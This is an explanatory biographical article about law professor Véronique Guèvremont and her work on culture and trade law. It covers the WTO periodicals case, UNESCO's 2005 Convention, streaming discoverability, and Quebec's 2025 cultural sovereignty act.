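# Véronique Guèvremont, law professor at Université Laval and holder of the UNESCO Chair on the Diversity of Cultural Expressions

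## Legal education, doctoral work and the professorship at Université Laval

Véronique Guèvremont is a full professor of law at Université Laval in Quebec City who specialises in how international law treats culture. She has held the UNESCO Chair on the Diversity of Cultural Expressions since its creation in November 2016. She also helps lead work on arts, media and cultural diversity at OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and digital technology. She previously worked for the Quebec government in Brussels and for UNESCO.

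Much of her writing deals with the conflict between trade rules and cultural policy. Magazines and films are goods sold across borders, but they also carry a language and a way of seeing that a society may want to keep alive. To protect these, governments subsidise local film-makers or reserve airtime for local songs. Trade agreements, however, treat cultural works as merchandise, and one of their central rules forbids states from favouring domestic products over foreign ones.

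Some states protect themselves by negotiating a cultural exemption, a clause that keeps cultural industries outside some or all of a trade agreement's obligations. Canada obtained one in its free trade agreements with the United States, in exchange for letting the United States retaliate with measures of equal commercial effect. The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) contain no general clause of this kind, and the United States challenged Canada's magazine policy at the WTO in 1996.

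### Canada–Periodicals

The complaint concerned split-run magazines. A publisher makes a split-run edition by taking a magazine written for its home market and selling advertising in it aimed at readers in a second country. Revenue from the home edition has already covered most of the editorial costs, so the publisher can offer that advertising cheaply. Canada banned the import of such editions, and in 1995 it reinforced the ban with an excise tax that also covered editions printed inside the country. The tax was 80 per cent of the value of all the advertisements in an issue, and it did not apply to ordinary Canadian magazines.

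Canada defended the tax as much on economic grounds as on cultural ones. It argued that circulation attracts advertising, which pays for the good editorial content that attracts readers, so a magazine that loses advertising can afford less good content and then loses readers. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report deciding the case, *Canada – Certain Measures Concerning Periodicals* (1997), foreign titles already accounted for 81.4 per cent of newsstand circulation and just over half of the total circulation of English-language magazines for the general public.

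Canada argued first that the tax fell on advertising, which is a service, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's agreement on goods, did not apply. A separate agreement covers services, and Canada had made no commitments on advertising under it. The Appellate Body noted that Parliament had titled the measure a tax on split-run periodicals, that it applied to each issue, and that the publisher owed it, not the advertiser. Editorial content and advertising may each be partly a service, but together they make a physical product. Obligations under the two agreements can apply at the same time.

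Canada's other argument was about content. Under article III:2 of the GATT, a state may not tax an imported product more heavily than a "like" domestic one. Canada maintained that a magazine about Canadian events and people is a different product from an American magazine with Canadian advertisements in it. The panel that first heard the case had found that the products could be alike, based on one hypothetical example involving the Canadian magazine *Harrowsmith Country Life*. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the example compared two editions of the same magazine that could not have been on the Canadian market at the same time.

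The victory made little difference, because the second sentence of article III:2 is broader. It covers products that compete directly or can replace each other, and a tax breaches it by burdening the imported product more in a way that protects domestic production. Canada objected that nobody had appealed on that sentence, but the WTO judges ruled on it anyway. They found that newsmagazines such as *Time*, *Time Canada* and *Maclean's* compete directly, regardless of the Canadian content of *Maclean's*. Canada pointed out that market shares had barely moved in thirty years, which suggested weak competition. The judges replied that this would matter only if Canada had not been protecting the market. They called the size of the tax "beyond excessive, indeed, it is prohibitive". They based their finding that the tax was designed to protect domestic production partly on the government's own statements.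 In one, the government described the magazine industry as "a vital element of Canadian cultural expression" and promised to steer advertising revenue towards it.

The ruling mattered for cultural policy because of how those statements were treated. Canada's cultural purpose counted in its favour at no point in the analysis. Content was relevant only to whether readers would swap one magazine for another, and the declared wish to keep Canadian magazines alive was used as evidence of protectionism.

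The Appellate Body also reversed the panel on postal rates. The federal culture department had been paying Canada Post to carry eligible Canadian magazines at a discount. The GATT allows subsidies to domestic producers, but the judges held that this covers only money a government spends on its producers, and that reduced postage, like a tax cut, did not qualify. Canada could still subsidize its publishers directly, but it could no longer use a discriminatory tax to reserve the advertising market for them.

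Ottawa tried again with a law about services, Bill C-55 (the Foreign Publishers Advertising Services Act), which was to stop foreign publishers from selling advertising aimed mainly at the Canadian market. According to a Government of Canada summary, the word "services" in the title anticipated a challenge under trade law. Naqvi argued in the *Ottawa Law Review* that parts of the bill still broke Canada's trade obligations. No tribunal settled the point, because the two governments made a deal. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to Bill C-55* explained in May 1999 that Canada would open two controlled forms of access, one of them for foreign publishers that invested in the country. *Bill C-55* (Parliament of Canada, 1999) received assent that June.

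The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, objected to the aim of guaranteeing domestic magazines a share of the market, which it considered industrial policy rather than cultural policy. The objection has some force, since the tax sheltered a trade magazine like *Pulp & Paper Canada* as readily as *Maclean's*. But Canada's account of the market also shows why the two kinds of policy are hard to separate, because advertising pays for the writing.

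### The 2005 Convention and its article 20

Eight years after the ruling, in 2005, states adopted UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (the 2005 Convention). "Diversity of cultural expressions" refers roughly to the variety of works, goods and services through which groups and societies express their cultures. According to the preamble, these works have both an economic and a cultural nature, and states must not treat them "as solely having commercial value".

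At its core, the Convention permits states to make cultural policy, a sovereign right that article 5 reaffirms. Under article 6, they may regulate, spend public money, support artists and fund public broadcasting, among other things. They may also provide opportunities for domestic works among those available on their territory, including through rules on language. A radio quota for French-language songs fits that description. The duties are softer, and under article 7 states "shall endeavour" to create an environment in which people can make and have access to their own cultural expressions and those of others. Article 9 requires them to report to UNESCO every four years. No state may invoke the Convention to infringe human rights, and a state that supports its own culture should also seek to stay open to others.

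Article 20 deals with conflicts between such measures and trade obligations, and its two paragraphs are in tension. The first requires parties to foster "mutual supportiveness" between the Convention and their other treaties, and to take the Convention into account when they interpret those treaties or enter into new obligations. They must do so "without subordinating this Convention to any other treaty". The second provides that nothing in the Convention modifies the parties' rights and obligations under other treaties.

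If Canada had passed its magazine tax after 2005, it could have cited article 6 of the Convention as authority for the tax, and the first paragraph of article 20 as a reason to read the GATT with culture in mind. But it would probably have lost again, because the second paragraph of article 20 leaves the GATT's rule on equal taxation unchanged, and the United States has never joined the Convention and isn't bound by it. The Convention is more useful earlier, when governments are negotiating a new trade agreement and can still refuse commitments on culture or hold out for a cultural exemption.

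Enforcement is also weak. A WTO ruling binds the losing state, but under article 25 of the Convention, parties in dispute negotiate, may agree on mediation, and can then turn to a conciliation commission whose proposal they need only consider in good faith. A state can opt out of conciliation when it joins. Guèvremont does not deny that the Convention is loosely binding, but she does not regard it as ineffective for that reason. In 2023 she and Clémence Varin, a regular co-author, published "When low level of constraint and effectiveness go hand in hand", one of several articles on the Convention in her Chair's list of peer-reviewed work, *Articles dans des revues à comité de lecture*.

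The Convention applies whatever the technology, including streaming, but the policy tools are hard to apply to streaming services. A quota works on a radio station because the station has one schedule of fixed length, every listener hears the same songs, and the regulator that licenses the station can count them. A streaming service has a vast catalogue and no schedule, and its software picks the few titles that each subscriber sees first. A service could meet a quota by filling a third of its catalogue with local music, even if hardly anyone came across a local song. It may also have no licence or office in the country.

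Discoverability means whether a work is available online and whether people who were not looking for it can find it. Outsiders can check availability fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether people can come across the work, because that depends on rankings and recommendations that the company controls and that differ from user to user. Quebec passed a law on discoverability in 2025. Guèvremont was working on state intervention on digital platforms well before that. Her profile at Laval's school of international studies (ESEI, *Véronique Guèvremont*) includes a 2019 conference paper on the topic with Varin and Iris Richer.

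### Quebec, Brussels and Paris

Guèvremont earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in law at Laval, according to a 2017 fact sheet from the Chaire UNESCO sur la diversité des expressions culturelles, which gives no years for either. The faculty already had a specialist in the field, Ivan Bernier, now professor emeritus. He was one of the drafters of the 2005 Convention and had been working on culture and trade for years. Bernier (1998) cites an American law journal article on the magazine dispute involving Canada.

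She then worked in government as head of European affairs at Quebec's general delegation in Brussels, one of the province's offices abroad, from 1999 to 2002. Université Laval's *Véronique Guèvremont*, the fullest of her profiles, gives these dates. The profile and the Chair's fact sheet both list her as an associate expert in UNESCO's cultural policies division from 2003 to 2005, while states were negotiating the Convention. Neither source credits her with any part of the text, though the fact sheet does credit Bernier.

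Guèvremont seems to have begun teaching at Laval in 2006. The Laval profiles give no starting year, and the date comes from ScholarLink's *Dr. Véronique Guèvremont*, an aggregator's copy of a biography and a weaker source than the others. If the date is right, she taught for about three years before finishing her doctorate in international law at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2009. The jury awarded the doctorate a "very honorable" mention with its congratulations.

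### The thesis and the 2013 book

The profiles give neither the title nor the supervisor of Guèvremont's thesis, and web searches turn up no catalogue record. *Émergence et circulation de concepts juridiques en droit international de l'environnement* (Ruiz Fabri, Gradoni and colleagues, 2008) lists her as a Paris 1 doctoral student on the research team in October 2008, which is consistent with a degree the following year. Hélène Ruiz Fabri, a Paris 1 professor, led that project, but this does not establish that she supervised the thesis, and a team report on environmental law does not show what the thesis argued.

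In 2013 the Brussels publisher Bruylant published Guèvremont's *Valeurs non marchandes et droit de l'OMC* ("Non-market values and WTO law"). Non-market values are aims such as culture, health or the environment that a state may set against free trade. The available profiles do not link the book to her doctorate, completed four years earlier, or describe its argument, and no scholarly review of it has been found. It is therefore unclear from this evidence how much room Guèvremont thinks WTO law leaves for such values.

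The legal problem in the title arises from Article XX of the GATT, which lists aims for which a state may depart from the ordinary rules. These include public morals, human health and the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, which covers at least part of environmental policy. The state must show that its measure serves a listed aim and is not applied as arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The list includes national treasures but not culture in general. In the magazine case, Canada had to defend its import ban under a paragraph about enforcing other laws, and the panel rejected that defence. A government with a cultural aim must either fit it under an exception written for something else or persuade the judges to interpret the GATT in light of treaties from outside the WTO.

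Guèvremont has written on the relation between WTO law and outside treaties. The contents page of *Les sources et les normes*, a collective volume that Pedone published in 2012 after a 2010 conference in Nice, lists her chapter on how multilateral treaties fit together. Ouellet (2013) reviewed the volume in light of a debate that began in 1996, when the Appellate Body declared that the GATT must not be read in "clinical isolation" from public international law. He singled out her chapter as particularly rich on two relationships. The first is between the WTO's own agreements, such as those on goods and services, whose relationship was the basis of Canada's defence in the magazine case. The second is between WTO agreements and treaties concluded elsewhere, the category that includes article 20 of the 2005 Convention. Richard Ouellet teaches in the same faculty as Guèvremont, so he is not a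 fully independent reviewer. His main complaint about the book was that no chapter cut across all the sources of WTO law and asked whether the case law on isolation had been consistent.

### The professorship

At Laval, Guèvremont teaches public international law, international cultural law and WTO law. The combination is unusual and useful for this subject, since a student who knows only the Convention will miss the rights and obligations under other treaties, including the WTO agreements, that article 20 leaves unchanged. By November 2016 she was also the faculty's vice-dean for graduate studies and research, according to *Une formation de haut niveau en droit international de la culture* (2016), the Université Laval press release that announced the Chair.

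The year before, she had created the Clinic for Cultural Law and Copyright. In a law clinic, students work on practical legal questions under a teacher's supervision. Both Laval profiles date the clinic to 2015 but do not describe its clients or output, so its reach is hard to judge. The plan for the Chair included clinical teaching, along with courses and individual supervision of research projects for students at every level.

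Her later publications often examine areas where two bodies of law overlap. In 2018 she edited a volume on the interaction between the 2005 Convention and UNESCO's convention on intangible cultural heritage, which covers living traditions such as crafts and rituals. In 2019 she published a long article on culture and development in international law. The same year she returned to the cultural exemption with an article on the "certainties and uncertainties" of its status in the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement.

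## The UNESCO Chair and expert work for UNESCO and the Francophonie

A UNESCO Chair is a research and teaching programme that a university runs as part of a UNESCO network for cooperation between universities in different countries. The holder is a professor employed by the university, not a UNESCO official. Université Laval launched Guèvremont's Chair, the twentieth in Canada, on 17 November 2016.

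The launch dealt with how to apply the 2005 Convention online, which states were then working out. Simon Brault, head of the Canada Council for the Arts, lectured on building a public digital movement, and a colloquium the next day was about what governments could do for culture in the digital age. The Chair built on more than twenty years of work at the faculty, at first mainly by Ivan Bernier, and added partnerships with governments and artists' groups.

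According to the fact sheet from the Chaire UNESCO sur la diversité des expressions culturelles, the Chair studies the legal aspects of implementing the Convention. Its research covers four themes, all of which involve digital technology: states' domestic cultural policies, the place of culture in sustainable development, cooperation with developing countries, and the defence of cultural diversity in international forums, especially trade negotiations.

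The Chair promises independent thinking about the Convention, but it also offers its expertise to UNESCO, to the states that have joined the Convention and to artists' organisations, and these aims can conflict. The fact sheet describes the Convention as a tool of sustainable development that deserves the attention of the whole academic community, so the Chair starts from the view that the treaty is worth having. The Chair is a good source on how the Convention works but is less likely to present the case against it.

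### The 2025 colloquium and the database of trade clauses

The Chair marked the Convention's twentieth anniversary with a colloquium on 22–24 October 2025, organised with a public law research centre at Université de Montréal. *La culture face aux algorithmes* (2025), the Chair's programme for the event, addresses whether states can still exercise cultural sovereignty when foreign companies set the rules of the digital environment. According to its introduction, such sovereignty was always relative, because states never fully controlled what culture crossed their borders and free trade agreements had narrowed their choices well before recommendation algorithms did.

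Six workshops addressed parts of the question, including discoverability, the cultural exemption in digital trade, generative AI and copyright, and Indigenous digital culture. Each gave half its time to talks and half to discussion. Guèvremont chaired the workshop on linguistic diversity, where the main speaker was Francis Verreault-Paul, chief of the Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador. The programme lists the Chair's questions and the participants, but no conclusions. The speakers were mostly academics, officials and representatives of creators and producers. None represented a streaming service or AI developer, although the colloquium was largely about such companies.

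On the second day, Guèvremont, Charles Martin and the doctoral student Charlotte Tessier presented the Chair's database of cultural clauses in bilateral and regional trade agreements. A government that wants a cultural exemption has to propose wording, and knowing what other states have obtained helps. Guèvremont had recommended a tool of this kind to UNESCO twelve years earlier.

### The jurists' network and the first digital reports

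That recommendation came through RIJDEC, the Réseau international de juristes pour la diversité des expressions culturelles. This international network of lawyers began at Laval's law faculty, according to a contributor's biography in *Diversity of Cultural Expressions in The Digital Era*. In June 2013 Guèvremont presented a 28-page preliminary report to the Conference of Parties, the assembly of all states that have joined the Convention. A longer report followed in November, written by six members of the network under her direction with Quebec government support. It went to the Intergovernmental Committee, the smaller body that prepares the conference's decisions.

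In *Implementation of the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity*, Guèvremont, Bernier and colleagues (2013) took it as settled that the Convention applies online and thought the main difficulty lay in the market. A few companies, such as Google, Netflix and Amazon, increasingly controlled access to cultural works, and works in under-represented languages were becoming harder to find as the amount of material grew. Digital tools also made it cheaper to produce and distribute work in countries with little older infrastructure, but Guèvremont and her colleagues thought those countries would benefit only with suitable policies.

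They also answered the objection that states cannot regulate what people see online. They argued that companies already blocked some videos country by country and detected users' locations, so governments could exert more control if they wanted to. This is a good argument that states can reach foreign companies, but a weaker one that they can regulate discoverability, which is much harder to check than a blocked video.

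The twelve recommendations were modest, and the authors said they had taken UNESCO's limited resources into account. They suggested giving digital projects priority in the Convention's fund for developing countries, drawing up an inventory of new cultural trades, and having experts compile model cultural clauses for trade agreements, but did not call for a new treaty.

### From reports to operational guidelines

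Operational guidelines are the usual way to make the Convention's general language specific. The committee drafts them and the Conference of Parties approves them, without states having to ratify them. UNESCO's *Digital issues and their impact on promoting the diversity of cultural expressions* (2015) traces how the digital guidelines came about. The committee first discussed the subject in December 2012. The following autumn, UNESCO's staff sent out a questionnaire, which 35 parties and nine civil society organisations answered. They also received seven discussion papers, one of them from RIJDEC. Canada and France then put digital issues on the committee's agenda for December 2014.

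At that meeting the parties decided that the Convention did not need to change because it was already technologically neutral. They preferred guidelines, and agreed that these should give examples of "positive rather than protectionist measures". The Conference of Parties approved the guidelines at its session of 12–15 June 2017, according to UNESCO's *Operational Guidelines on the Implementation of the Convention in the Digital Environment* (2017). In a notice, UNESCO (2017) reported that representatives of 144 countries and the European Union were among those who approved them.

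Guèvremont's documented contribution to the guidelines was preparatory work. UNESCO's 2015 paper cites her June 2013 report and notes that the parties were invited to read it, but does not credit her with any of the guidelines' wording. Her network was one of several contributors, though an early one.

The guidelines deal directly with the problem that radio-style quotas cannot solve. Under them, states should aim to ensure that people can find national and local works online. States should also encourage companies to be more open about the data behind their algorithms, and promote algorithms that give users a wider range of works. In trade talks, they should consider cultural clauses that also cover electronic commerce. But most of these commitments are weak. Parties "shall aim to" act or "are encouraged" to, and online platforms are only encouraged to follow the guidelines, so a government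 breaks no rule if it never discusses algorithms with a streaming company.

### Whether a weakly binding treaty can work

Guèvremont defends the Convention mainly by arguing that such weakness matters less than lawyers tend to think. In *When low level of constraint and effectiveness go hand in hand*, Guèvremont and Varin (2023) borrowed three meanings of effectiveness from research on environmental treaties: whether states comply with the rules, whether the treaty changes what they do, and whether it solves the problem that led them to sign it.

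They concede that compliance is often impossible to judge, because nobody can say when a state has failed to "endeavour to create" a favourable environment for culture. An important exception is article 16, which requires developed countries to give preferential treatment to artists and cultural works from developing countries, for instance through easier entry or market access. Compliance is clearer here because a state either grants this treatment or does not. They cite a protocol to the European Union's trade agreement with Caribbean states, which eases access to the European market for certain Caribbean cultural services.

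Their case rests mostly on changes in behaviour and on the programmes UNESCO set up to encourage them. One of these is a bank of experts, created in 2010 with European Union money, from which developing countries can choose specialists to help them write cultural policy. By 2015 the programme had sent 37 missions and helped 13 countries produce 23 policies, strategies and similar documents. By early 2022 the bank had 42 experts from 35 countries.

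Another part is the series of Global Reports, published in 2015, 2018 and 2022, which assess the parties' progress against 22 indicators. UNESCO's staff chose the four goals behind the indicators, and Guèvremont and Varin note that these do not simply repeat the treaty's own objectives. One example is gender equality, on which the Convention contains no specific commitment. The share of parties reporting measures for it in the culture sector still rose from 5 per cent in the first report to 77 per cent in the third. Guèvremont and Varin take this as evidence that monitoring can influence governments without binding them.

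They find a similar effect in trade. Parties to the Convention signed 25 free trade or economic partnership agreements between 2017 and 2020, and 19 of these contained clauses recognising the special nature of cultural goods or services. South Korea agreed a protocol on cultural cooperation with the European Union and then put similar clauses into six agreements with other countries.

The evidence is suggestive, but it does not fully support Guèvremont and Varin's conclusion that the treaty's effectiveness "has been demonstrated" with regard to states' freedom to make cultural policy. Much of it comes from governments' reports about themselves, and a government may start reporting a policy because UNESCO has started asking about it. The trade figures lack a comparison with states outside the Convention or with the years before it, and Canada was obtaining cultural exemptions long before 2005.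 Guèvremont and Varin acknowledge that they cannot trace each clause to the Convention, and that the data do not allow a thorough test of whether the Convention solves the problems it was written to address.

### The Reflection Group

In June 2023 the Conference of Parties returned to the digital environment and called for an in-depth reflection on it. That September, UNESCO advertised for experts to join a Reflection Group. According to UNESCO's *Call for Experts* (2023), the group was to share experience of applying the Convention online and write recommendations, which would go to the committee in February 2025 and then to the conference that June.

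The group had 18 members and held its first working session in Quebec City in May 2024, according to *UNESCO Reflection Group on the Digital*, published by the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE), a Canadian federation of creators' and producers' organisations. Guèvremont was one of the members. CDCE's *Diversity of Cultural Expressions in the Digital Age and AI* (2025), an announcement of a public discussion at Laval, names her and Destiny Tchéhouali, a communication professor at Université du Québec à Montréal, as experts from the group. This is the clearest record that she sat on a UNESCO expert body during the digital debate.

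In December 2024, the group made eleven recommendations. The first was to adopt an additional protocol to the Convention. The recommendations are collective, so they do not show which ones Guèvremont pressed for. CDCE backed all eleven, but its *Recommendations of the Reflection Group on the diversity of cultural expressions* (2025) called the protocol a medium-term objective that should not delay the other ten.

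### What a protocol could add

The parties had seven legal options before them in June 2025. The International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), which brings together about thirty national groups like CDCE, set them out in *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025). Four would not be binding: revised guidelines, a general declaration, an action plan, or a recommendation by UNESCO's General Conference. The other three would be binding: an amendment to the Convention, a declaration fixing the meaning of its existing articles, or a protocol, which is a separate treaty attached to the Convention that can create new duties for the states that ratify it.

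Guidelines cannot create such duties. To take a hypothetical example, a protocol could require every party to make streaming services report how often they recommend local works. A state that passed no such law would be in breach of the protocol, whereas the guidelines only encourage states to act. The published accounts of the debate mention no draft protocol.

Even a strong protocol would bind only states and would affect companies only through national laws. Like the Convention, it would not bind the United States or cancel a party's trade commitments to that country. Unless the protocol created a new dispute procedure, a breach would lead at most to the Convention's optional conciliation.

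IFCCD argues that a protocol is needed because existing texts fall short. It finds that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI mentions the diversity of cultural expressions only in passing, and that its 2003 recommendation on multilingualism online gives more attention to copyright blocking access than to creators losing control of their work. The World Intellectual Property Organization has held many discussions on AI but says they are not preparation for new rules. IFCCD speaks for creators and rights holders, who would gain from stricter rules, but its reading of these texts is detailed and easy to check. It admits that a binding instrument takes a long time and suggests using the 2021 recommendation as a basis for faster action.

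This campaign is in some tension with Guèvremont's own article. If a treaty can change behaviour without much constraint, the case for a binding protocol is less obvious. The two positions may be compatible, because most of the successes in the article involve governments doing what they were already inclined to do, such as supporting their own artists. Regulating a foreign platform can bring governments into conflict with a powerful company and its home government, and a firm obligation shared with other states might help them resist that pressure.

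Guèvremont and Varin recount that fifteen independent experts wrote an ambitious first draft of the Convention, with duties to achieve results in promoting diversity. Government negotiators then weakened those duties considerably, partly because of opposition from the United States. Negotiators could similarly weaken a protocol that began as an expert recommendation.

### Where the protocol stands in late 2026

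The Conference of Parties did not adopt a protocol in June 2025. According to CDCE (2025), it asked UNESCO's staff to study the feasibility of one alongside the other legal options and ordered an update of the 2017 guidelines to take account of generative AI.

At its session of 17–20 February 2026, the committee went further and agreed to recommend that the conference adopt an additional protocol, IFCCD (2026) reported. CDCE (2026) described the support as near-unanimous and named the governments of Canada and Quebec among the supporters. Both organisations campaign for the protocol and neither names a state that opposed it, so it is hard to tell how firm the agreement is or which members did not support it.

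Revising the guidelines was more contentious. IFCCD objected to language recognising a "right to use AI" as part of artistic freedom, and wanted stronger protection for copyright. The committee allowed more time, with further work due in autumn 2026.

The protocol has the committee's backing but remains a proposal in late 2026, as the next Conference of Parties is in 2027. CDCE pointed out that even if the conference adopts the text, it must go through further approval steps in the United Nations system. Binding rules are therefore probably years away.

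### The Francophonie

The Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF), the intergovernmental body of French-speaking states and governments, has taken up many of the same concerns. In *Comment la découvrabilité est devenue un enjeu politique majeur de la Francophonie* (2026), an interview with the news site Le Petit Journal, Tchéhouali describes how discoverability entered French-speaking countries' cultural policies, moving from Beirut to Quebec and then to UNESCO. At their summit in Phnom Penh on 15–16 November 2026, the OIF's heads of state and government said they feared that digital technology would make cultures and languages more uniform. In their declaration, the OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026), they recalled the organisation's work on making French-language content discoverable.

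Guèvremont's documented connection with the OIF is through the Chair. The OIF was a partner in the October 2025 colloquium. Kanel Engandja Ngoulou, one of its project coordinators, spoke on the discoverability panel, and Zahra Kamil, its representative for the Americas, gave an address. This shows a working relationship, but not that Guèvremont has written studies or legal advice for the organisation.

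## Advice to the Quebec and Canadian governments

Quebec's discoverability act of December 2025 grew out of a report that Guèvremont co-signed. In spring 2023 the province's culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, set up a four-member advisory committee. Guèvremont sat on it with Louise Beaudoin, a former Parti Québécois culture minister; Clément Duhaime, a diplomat and former administrator of the OIF; and Patrick Taillon, who teaches constitutional law at Laval. Lacombe asked them how to protect access to Quebec culture online, make French-language works more prominent on digital platforms, and defend Quebec's linguistic distinctiveness. All four signed both of the committee's reports, so the positions in them are not Guèvremont's alone.

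### The 2024 report and Quebec's power to legislate

*La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère du numérique* (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2024) made 32 recommendations. It reported that in 2022, Quebec performers accounted for 8 per cent of music streams in the province, and only 8.6 per cent of the 10,000 most-played tracks were in French.

These figures don't show why people choose other music. The report cites a survey of young Quebecers in which 30 per cent named not knowing Quebec artists as an obstacle and 28 per cent named lack of interest. Making French-language works more visible could help those who don't know the artists, but it would do less for those who aren't interested.

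The committee chose to promote works originally created in French, wherever they come from, rather than Quebec works as such. This would include a French-language film from Senegal but exclude a dubbed Hollywood film. The choice was partly diplomatic, because Quebec needed allies against the platforms and other French-speaking states would gain from the same rule.

Canada's division of powers dates from 1867 and does not mention online culture, so a court has to decide what a law really regulates and which existing power covers that. Provinces have power over private law, including sales, rentals and consumer protection, and over local matters, which the committee takes to include culture. Quebec already regulates bookshops and cinemas, and in the committee's view, Quebec keeps that power when the same book or film reaches people over the internet. The federal government controls telecommunications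 networks that cross provincial borders, which the committee called the "pipes" and "signals". The committee argued that the content and the transactions between companies and customers fall under Quebec's jurisdiction.

The argument is weakest on broadcasting. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, considers a constitutional challenge almost certain, according to iPhone in Canada's *Quebec’s Streaming Bill Could Kill Your Netflix Library* (2025). Courts have repeatedly held that provinces cannot regulate broadcasting, and Quebec therefore probably cannot impose its own rules if streaming counts as broadcasting. If it does not, the federal Online Streaming Act may itself be open to legal challenge.

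The committee saw this risk and suggested two ways to reduce it. Quebec could give its law a different purpose from the federal one. The federal law regulates a type of company, whereas Quebec's would give its residents a right against anyone who offers culture to the public. General private law of this kind applies even to federally regulated companies, unless it interferes with the core of a federal power.

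The other protection the committee proposed was an agreement with Ottawa. It compared this to supply management in farming, where federal and provincial laws support each other and foreign producers find it hard to argue that the wrong government acted. Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues (2026) wrote in the committee's second report, *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l’ère de l’IA*, that the proposal had not led to an agreement. The Quebec act therefore rests on the province's powers alone, which makes it easier to challenge than the committee had intended.

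### From the report to the discoverability act

Lacombe (2025), in *Loi affirmant la souveraineté culturelle du Québec*, a memorandum to cabinet dated 9 May 2025, cited the committee's recommendation 21, which called for a bill guaranteeing a right to French-language cultural works and to their discoverability. A Gouvernement du Québec leaflet of the same title also traces the act to the committee's report. The National Assembly passed the act unanimously, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025).

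The memorandum also explains an important departure from the committee's advice. The committee wanted to put the new right beside the "right to live in French" in Quebec's Charter of human rights and freedoms, among the rights that override ordinary laws. Judges would then have decided, case by case, whether a platform had unreasonably limited access to French-language works.

Lacombe instead placed the right among the Charter's economic and social rights, where it applies only "to the extent and according to the standards provided for by law". The memorandum says openly that this lets the government, not the courts, decide what the right contains. People could still sue a company to stop a violation, and could claim punitive damages if it was intentional, but claimants have little to enforce until regulations set the standards. The committee's second report says the act put its recommendation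 into effect, which is generous, because the 2024 report had warned that rights in this part of the Charter rank lower.

#### Whom the act covers and what it requires

*An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (2025) covers online services for watching video or listening to music and other audio, as well as companies that make televisions or devices that connect to them. Services that mainly offer Indigenous content are exempt. The government can extend the act to other kinds of cultural content by regulation. The committee had recommended this flexibility because technology changes quickly.

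The original bill excluded social media, but Geist (2025) reported that the government removed that exclusion during detailed study. Lacombe said he did not currently intend to regulate social media users, but wanted to keep the option of regulating services that offer audio or video. Geist pointed out that many social media services already offer both.

The act itself imposes few duties. Platforms that meet certain criteria must register with the minister, and users must be able to switch an interface to French easily. Television makers must provide access to designated public or non-profit services whose content is mostly original French-language work, without charging those services.

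The act leaves the most important questions to regulations: how much French-language content a platform must offer and how prominently it must recommend that content. The 2024 report had proposed that the law itself require every set of recommendations to include at least one work originally in French. The act contains no such rule, though the government could adopt one by regulation. The committee was more cautious about quotas, saying only that Quebec might eventually consider them. It cited France, where 40 per cent of a video service's catalogue must be works originally in French unless the service negotiates an alternative.

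Quebec adopted a similar system of alternatives that closely follows the report. A platform can negotiate an agreement to replace some of its obligations with other measures, provided these serve the law's aims at least as well. For example, a music service might fund French-language artists instead of following a rule about playlists. The committee wanted the minister to publish these agreements and limit their duration. The act requires both, with a maximum term of four years, and also requires government approval.

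#### Enforcement and the missing regulations

A new office in the culture ministry, the Bureau de la découvrabilité des contenus culturels, is to monitor compliance. If a company breaks the rules, the minister can order it to comply. Ignoring the order can bring a penalty of $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million over a year. Prosecution can lead to a fine of $30,000 to $300,000, which doubles for a second offence and triples for later ones.

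The minister can also demand data on how much French-language content a service carries, how easily people can find it and how much of it they consume. This partly addresses outsiders' inability to see how a platform ranks works. But the public has no right to see the documents and will depend on the report the minister must publish at least every three years.

In June 2026 the committee wrote that the registration system still had to be built, and it urged the government to adopt the necessary regulations quickly. It is unconfirmed whether the government had adopted any by December 2026. The act also comes into force only on dates the government chooses. In his memorandum, Lacombe had expected the immediate economic effects to be negligible or nil, with the main effects coming after the first regulations.

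### Could the rules drive streaming services away?

Geist's main practical objection is that such rules may drive streaming services out of Quebec or leave subscribers there with less to watch. Suppose the government required 20 per cent of a service's titles to be originally in French, and the service had 500 such titles out of 5,000. It could meet the quota by adding 625 French-language titles or by removing 2,500 of the others. Removing titles might be cheaper, but subscribers would lose half the catalogue and gain no French-language titles.

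Companies have carried out threats of this kind in Canada. According to the committee's second report, Meta has blocked Canadian news on Facebook and Instagram since 2023 rather than take part in a federal scheme to compensate publishers. Google threatened to do the same, then agreed to pay about $100 million a year. A video service has more to lose by leaving because it sells its catalogue directly to subscribers. According to Lacombe, 54 per cent of Quebec internet users subscribe to Netflix. A smaller catalogue therefore seems more likely than a complete withdrawal, at least for the largest services.

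The committee proposed a flexible law that would apply only to companies above a certain volume of business, introduce obligations gradually and allow substitute agreements. It also hoped that similar rules in other countries would become a common standard. This approach should make companies less likely to withdraw, but its flexibility also gives them a reason to threaten to, because a credible threat could win them an easier agreement. In 2026 the committee warned that substitute agreements must not become a refuge for inadequate compromises.

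Critics also argue that the law is unnecessary. As iPhone in Canada noted, Netflix already lets people browse by language and Amazon lets them set language preferences. These tools mainly help people who are already looking for something in French, while the act is also meant to reach those who are not. In a survey cited in the cabinet memorandum, 97 per cent of people who used platforms to watch and discover works online had used personalised recommendations at least occasionally. This supports the act's focus on recommendations, but it does not show that people would watch more French-language works if platforms recommended them.

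### The stalled Online Streaming Act

The committee's case for a Quebec law became stronger as the federal law stalled. The Online Streaming Act became law in April 2023 but left most of the details to the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the federal broadcasting regulator. In June 2024 the CRTC ordered certain large streaming services to contribute 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue to Canadian content. Amazon, Apple, Spotify and a film industry association that represents Netflix got permission to challenge the measures in court.

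On 21 May 2026 the CRTC raised the total requirement from 5 to 15 per cent. Less than two weeks later the federal culture minister, Marc Miller, asked it to reconsider and announced $600 million a year in public support for the audio and audiovisual sectors. Taxpayers would thus cover at least part of what the CRTC had wanted the platforms to pay.

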